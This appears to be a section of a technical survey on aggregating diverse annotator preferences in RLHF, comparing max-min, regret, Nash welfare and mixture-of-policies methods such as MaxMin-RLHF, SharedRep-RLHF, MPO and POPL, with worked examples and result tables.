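(1/α) log [(1/N) Σ_i e^(α r_i)]

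where r_i is the reward to person i and N is the number of people. As α approaches 0 the score becomes the average reward, and as α falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest one. In the example, the family selects A when α is 0, B when it is −0.5 and C when it is −1. A developer can therefore choose how strongly to favour the worse off, but no value of α is neutral.

### Changing one group's scale

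As an earlier section showed, comparisons don't fix a common scale between people, so a developer could multiply all of group 2's gains by 5 and treat its choices as noisier. Comparisons don't fix the zero point either. If the developer measured gains from a different original answer, one that group 1 liked just as much as the first and group 2 liked 10 units less, all of group 2's gains would rise by 10.

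| Rule | Original table | Group 2's gains × 5 | Group 2's gains + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | C | A |
| Max-min | C | B | A |
| Min-max regret | B | C | B |
| Nash welfare | B | B | A |

Scaling up group 2's gains shifts the weighted-sum choice towards group 2's favourite response, because larger gains count for more in a sum. It shifts the max-min choice away from that response, because max-min favours the worst-off group and group 2 now appears better off.

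Nash welfare is the only one of the four rules that is unaffected by how each group's rewards are scaled, but it needs a baseline. Park and colleagues mention a version that subtracts each person's lowest reward as the baseline. With only A, B and C available, this version selects B. Adding a response D, worth 0 to group 1 and −10 to group 2, lowers group 2's baseline and switches the selection to A, even though nobody would choose D.

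One convention gives each group's favourite response a value of 1 and its least favourite a value of 0. Max-min would then select B in the example. But this convention assumes that every group has the same amount at stake, and a student who can't afford college has more at stake than a customer who would only find the advice tedious.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, whose clustering step an earlier section described, trains the chatbot to maximise

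min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the reward function of group u. In each round, the algorithm calculates every group's expected reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and takes a reinforcement-learning step to raise it. The target can change from round to round as one group catches up with another.

Chakraborty and colleagues put the resulting chatbots through the GPT-4 test described earlier. The figures are win rates against the original Tulu2-7B:

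| Group prefers | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, first group 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school answers | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| PhD-level answers | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise answers | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Informative answers | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly answers | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

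MaxMin-RLHF shows large gains over the last column, but the single reward trained on equal groups is the fairer comparison because the clustering experiments also gave MaxMin-RLHF's reward models equal numbers of users from each group. MaxMin-RLHF's lead over that single reward is less than 3 points for five of the six groups, and the test was so small that each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. It is still encouraging that MaxMin-RLHF came out ahead for every group, and that improving one group's win rate does not seem to have lowered another's.

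### When the worst-off group is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested max-min training on unequal groups and found that it serves a small minority badly. The minority's reward model is trained on few comparisons, and if the minority is also the worst-off group, the algorithm mostly optimizes the reward estimated from the least data. In their rerun of the film-review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its scores came close to the majority's.

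Their own method keeps the max-min objective but models each group's reward as a weighted combination of a small set of basis rewards. All groups share the basis rewards, but each has its own weights, much as each person does in LoRe. The majority's comparisons then help to estimate what the two groups have in common.

In one test, the majority wanted concise film reviews and the minority wanted mostly positive ones with some regard for length. In the other, which used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions, while both gave some weight to correctness. These are the minority's average scores:

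| Minority's share | Film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the maths. At a 5% share, MaxMin-RLHF's maths answers beat those of this ideal policy for 4.9% of prompts, compared with 25.3% for SharedRep-RLHF. At 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF does better than SharedRep-RLHF. Shared basis rewards help a group with little data, but they can capture a group's preferences less accurately when it has enough data for its own model.

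The maths results are erratic. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, even though it had less data about the smaller minority, so results may differ a good deal between training runs. The theory is also too optimistic. Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for every group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, which can't hold in general because only a group's own comparisons show how it weights the basis rewards. If a group has made only one comparison, its weights remain uncertain however many comparisons the other groups make.

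### A floor instead of a maximum

Max-min gives the worst-off group absolute priority. A milder rule maximises the weighted sum, provided no group's reward falls below a chosen floor. In the example, a floor of 3 rules out A and selects B, and a floor of 5 leaves only C.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with linear rewards, setting a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Max-min is the special case in which the developer sets the floor as high as possible.

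Researchers fitted 15 weights to each of 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data, then applied several rules for combining the rewards. The weighted sum, ordinary RLHF and a vote-based rule all left some annotators worse off than a model that picked between responses at random. Setting a floor on how well each annotator fared prevented this by construction, but it lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of annotators accounted for most of this drop. Some of them may have truly unusual preferences, but others may be the people whose weights the researchers estimated least accurately.

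### Minimising the worst regret

Max-min can also give too much weight to a group that is hard to please. If no response could give group 2 more than half a unit, max-min would sacrifice almost any amount of group 1's gain to give group 2 a fraction of that half. Comparing groups by regret instead avoids this, because a group's regret is small when it could only have gained a little.

Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to combine the K policies that EM-DPO produces. The regret of group k under a shared policy π is

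R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[r_k] − E_π[r_k]

where π_k is the group's own policy. As in DPO, β log(π_k/π_ref) can stand in for the reward, since the two differ only by a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the subtraction.

Training starts with equal weights w_k on the groups. The algorithm runs DPO for a few batches, giving annotator i's comparisons a weight of Σ_k w_k γ_ik, where γ_ik is the probability that the annotator belongs to group k. It then calculates each group's regret R_k and multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηR_k), where η sets the size of the adjustment. These steps repeat, so groups that the current policy serves badly count for more in the next round.

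| Method | Worst regret, GlobalOpinionQA | Worst regret, personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Single DPO model | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Random choice among the K policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

On GlobalOpinionQA, the method roughly halved the worst regret, and the reported regret for the other three groups was zero. A single policy can achieve this because each group's own policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty. A shared policy that moves further from the original chatbot can therefore match or beat a group's own policy on reward alone, and the researchers count negative regret as zero.

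These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers measured regret for the groups that EM inferred, using the fitted policies. The personality data had three simulated personalities but the results list four groups, so at least one group can't correspond to a personality of its own. The experiment shows that the algorithm reduces the quantity it is designed to reduce. A direct test would measure regret using the simulated users' true preferences.

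### Mixing finished policies

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid the extra round of training by combining finished policies directly. Because the best policy for each reward has the form behind DPO, π_ref e^(r_k/β) rescaled, the best policy for an average of the rewards with weights λ_k that add up to 1 is

π(y | x) = Π_k π_k(y | x)^(λ_k) / Z(x, λ)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean of the separate policies.

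To get a max-min policy, MPO has to find the least favourable weights. By a standard theorem on games, the max-min problem is the same as choosing a policy after an opponent has chosen those weights. They minimise the average of log Z over prompts, and MPO finds them by taking gradient steps on the few weights instead of on a whole language model.

A geometric mean of the policies favours responses that every group finds acceptable. Suppose one specialised policy gives responses P, Q and R with probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, and another gives them with 2%, 28% and 70%. With equal weights, the normalised geometric mean gives Q 54% of the time. Tossing a coin to choose between the two policies would give Q only 28% of the time.

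Wang and colleagues tested MPO on three criteria, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comparing each chatbot's answers with those of the original Qwen 2.5-7B. The last two columns give the win rate on whichever criterion went worst:

| Method | Weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) | Strong KL penalty (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-criterion policy | 44.4% | 47.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Reward Soups, which averages the models' parameters | 44.8% | 50.0% |
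| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MPO came first in both cases, though with the weak penalty it still lost to the original chatbot on helpfulness more often than it won. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is also not fully direct, because the two methods weren't optimizing quite the same goals. MPO combined policies trained on the preference data, while MaxMin-RLHF used three ready-made reward models from the internet.

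The criteria were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and MPO's weight on humour fell almost to zero because the harmlessness policy was already funny enough. A low weight may mean that the other policies already satisfy a criterion, not that it is being neglected. Skipping the training takes more memory, because the developer has to keep all the separate policies.

### A menu of undominated policies

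Some methods identify the Pareto-optimal responses but don't choose a rule for combining the rewards. A response is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. In the example, A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, so the test can rule out bad options but can't determine which of the three to use.

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to learn a set of reward functions without group labels or a chosen K. Its method, POPL, starts with a population of random reward functions and shuffles the recorded comparisons. It keeps the reward functions that rank the first pair correctly, then those that also rank the second correctly, and so on, skipping any pair that no survivor ranks correctly. The last survivor goes into the next population. POPL reshuffles the comparisons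 and repeats this selection until the new population is full, then makes small random changes to the population and repeats the whole process.

When two comparisons contradict each other, whichever comes first in the shuffle takes priority. Different shuffles therefore preserve different groups' preferences. (This is the dictionary principle behind LORI, applied to single comparisons in random order.)

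On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, averaging POPL's reward functions gave the harmful answer to a jailbreak the higher score in 17.6% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. Using the 10th percentile of each response's scores instead of the average reduced this to 15.0%, slightly worse than the best DPL model's 13.4%. Both POPL versions matched annotators' helpfulness judgments about 66% of the time, two percentage points below the standard model. POPL adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model, which took less than an hour on one GPU.

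The supporting theorem assumes that people never make mistakes. With real data, a reward function can be kept because it matches a careless click that every other candidate fails to predict, so some of the reward functions kept may represent errors.

### How mistakes in the mixture carry through

All these rules assume the fitted components are correct. Choosing K is hard, so a developer should check what happens when K is wrong. For example, EM might split group 2 into two identical halves, or it might find the right groups but add a third component for the 2% of annotators who click almost at random. Suppose this third component gains 0.3 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.1 from C.

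| Rule | Correct groups | Group 2 split in two | Careless component added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum weighted by population share | A | A | A |
| Sum with equal weight per component | A | B | A |
| Max-min | C | C | A |
| Min-max regret | B | B | B |
| Nash welfare | B | C | B |

Splitting group 2 into two components makes any rule that counts components instead of people count it twice. The equal-weight sum then selects B instead of A, and Nash welfare selects C instead of B because it multiplies by group 2's gain twice. Raising each gain to the power of the group's population share would make Nash welfare select B again.

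The careless component alone determines the max-min choice. Its gains are the smallest for every response, so the rule maximises them and selects A, group 2's least favourite, even though the component represents only two per cent of annotators, who hardly cared about the answer. Min-max regret avoids this problem here because the careless component's regret is never more than 0.2. But a component that fits a few unusual annotators perfectly can have very large rewards, and its regrets would then outweigh everyone else's.

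Wang and colleagues recognise that a reward function that is always the lowest will determine the max-min policy, so they subtract β log E[e^(r/β)] from each reward, averaging over the original chatbot's responses. This removes arbitrary constants but not differences in scale, and a careless component can still do harm. Suppose the mixture has one real group and one component that represents random clicking, whose best policy is the original chatbot. MPO minimises log Z, which is zero when either policy has all the weight and negative in between, so it always chooses a blend that moves the chatbot part of the way back to the original.

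Using too few components causes a failure that is harder to notice, because max-min and regret can protect only the groups that the mixture has identified. If K = 2 and the fit divides the cheerful tenth of annotators between the blunt and cautious camps, the worst-off group may be missing from the calculation. A developer could repeat the calculation with several values of K to see whether the selected response changes.

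### Reporting preferences strategically

Annotators who know the rule may try to exploit it, and the best tactic depends on the rule. If group 2 exaggerates its gains fivefold, the weighted sum picks group 2's favourite, C, instead of A. Under max-min, a group can benefit by understating its gains. If group 1 reports a twentieth of its real gains, max-min picks A instead of C. Annotators don't report numbers directly, but they can exaggerate their gains by answering very consistently and understate them by answering partly at random.

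Park and colleagues give an example in which each annotator divides 100% between two answers according to how much they like each one. The rule takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the two figures to add up to 100%. All but one of the annotators report 20% and 80%, and the last annotator's true opinion is 60% and 40%. If everyone reports honestly, the lowest figures are 20% and 40%, and the result is 33% to 67%. If the last annotator instead reports 87% and 13%, the lowest figures are 20% and 13%, and the result is 60% to 40%, which is exactly what that annotator wants, however many others disagree.

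Park and colleagues propose a payment rule, based on a method from auction theory, that charges each annotator for the harm their report does to the others. The harm is how much further the result lies from the others' reported opinions than it would if the rule had ignored this annotator. Each annotator then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. But this assumes that annotators weigh money against the chatbot's behaviour at a known rate, and most of them are doing the job to earn money. Park and colleagues suggest implementing the payments as taxes or adjusted pay. A small panel of people with a real stake in the outcome is a more likely setting for the rule.

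Wojtowicz and colleagues look for rules that are strategyproof without payments, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. One rule decides each question by a separate vote and counts only which side each person takes, so exaggerating has no effect. Another picks a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. Under the second rule, the chatbot in the example would give A 60% of the time, C 40% of the time, and never the compromise B. On average, group 1 would gain 10.4 and group 2 would gain 3.0.

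Ignoring the intensity of preferences can lead to harmful choices. In the two-type example from earlier sections, a randomly chosen person would accept the harmful option 70% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from letting a randomly chosen person decide has no upper limit in the worst case, but it was limited in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine and chatbot responses.

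Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if annotators choose without noise and the model, faced with the same pairs as the annotators, picks each response at the predicted rate. Under those conditions, a false vote for salad mainly produces more salad. The steak-lovers in the earlier example could win by pretending to prefer salad to pasta because the policy there searched for the highest reward, so the false vote lowered pasta's score and let steak win. Most chatbots are closer to this second case.

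### Giving each user their own component

A developer can avoid much of this by giving each group its own policy instead of combining the rewards. If group 1 gets A and group 2 gets C, their gains are 14 and 6, a weighted average of 10.8, compared with 8.8 for the best shared response. The developer doesn't have to compare one group's gains with another's, since each policy optimizes a single reward function. Separate policies also remove most of the opportunities for strategic reporting, since an annotator who misleads the system mainly gets worse answers.

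The difficulty is finding out which group a user belongs to. If the system sends a fraction q of each group to the right policy, the average gain is 3.4 + 7.4q, which beats always giving A only when q is above 73%. Group 2 does better than it would with B only when q is above 60%. A few comparisons from a new user may be enough to identify the group if the groups are distinct. In a simulation with two hidden groups, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a small sample from each group, 2% as large as the training data, to select a suitable reward function from the set POPL produced. If the prompt or a note about the user contains a clue to the group, a router like MiCRo's can use it. While the group is uncertain, the system can also use a compromise such as B.

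The number of clusters, K, matters here too. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the total shortfall from serving people by cluster, with one term that grows with K and another that shrinks as the people within each cluster become more alike.

Some decisions can't be divided. A donated kidney goes to one patient, and a driverless car with failed brakes can't follow a different policy for each pedestrian. A chatbot that drafts a town's parking rules or plans a family holiday must satisfy several people with one answer. In such cases the developer needs one of the rules above and a defensible choice of scale.

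Other decisions look private but affect people outside the conversation. Stanford distinguishes private preferences, which concern only what a person receives, from "nosy" ones, which concern what others receive. Not wanting strangers to get instructions for building a bomb is a nosy but reasonable preference. A component fitted to users who want such instructions would reward providing them, without taking anyone else's reward function into account.

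Serving each person separately can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one, even when their nosy preferences are harmless, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970. Suppose there is one copy of a scandalous book. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. If each decides about his own reading, Prude refuses the book and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred Prude to read it. Many people would accept that outcome to let adults choose their own books, and would say that Prude's opinion of Lewd's reading shouldn't count, but they would not say the same about the bomb.

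A developer could use separate components for matters such as length, tone and level of detail, and one shared policy for answers that could hurt someone else. The developer would still have to decide which answers the shared policy covers, and people will disagree about that too.
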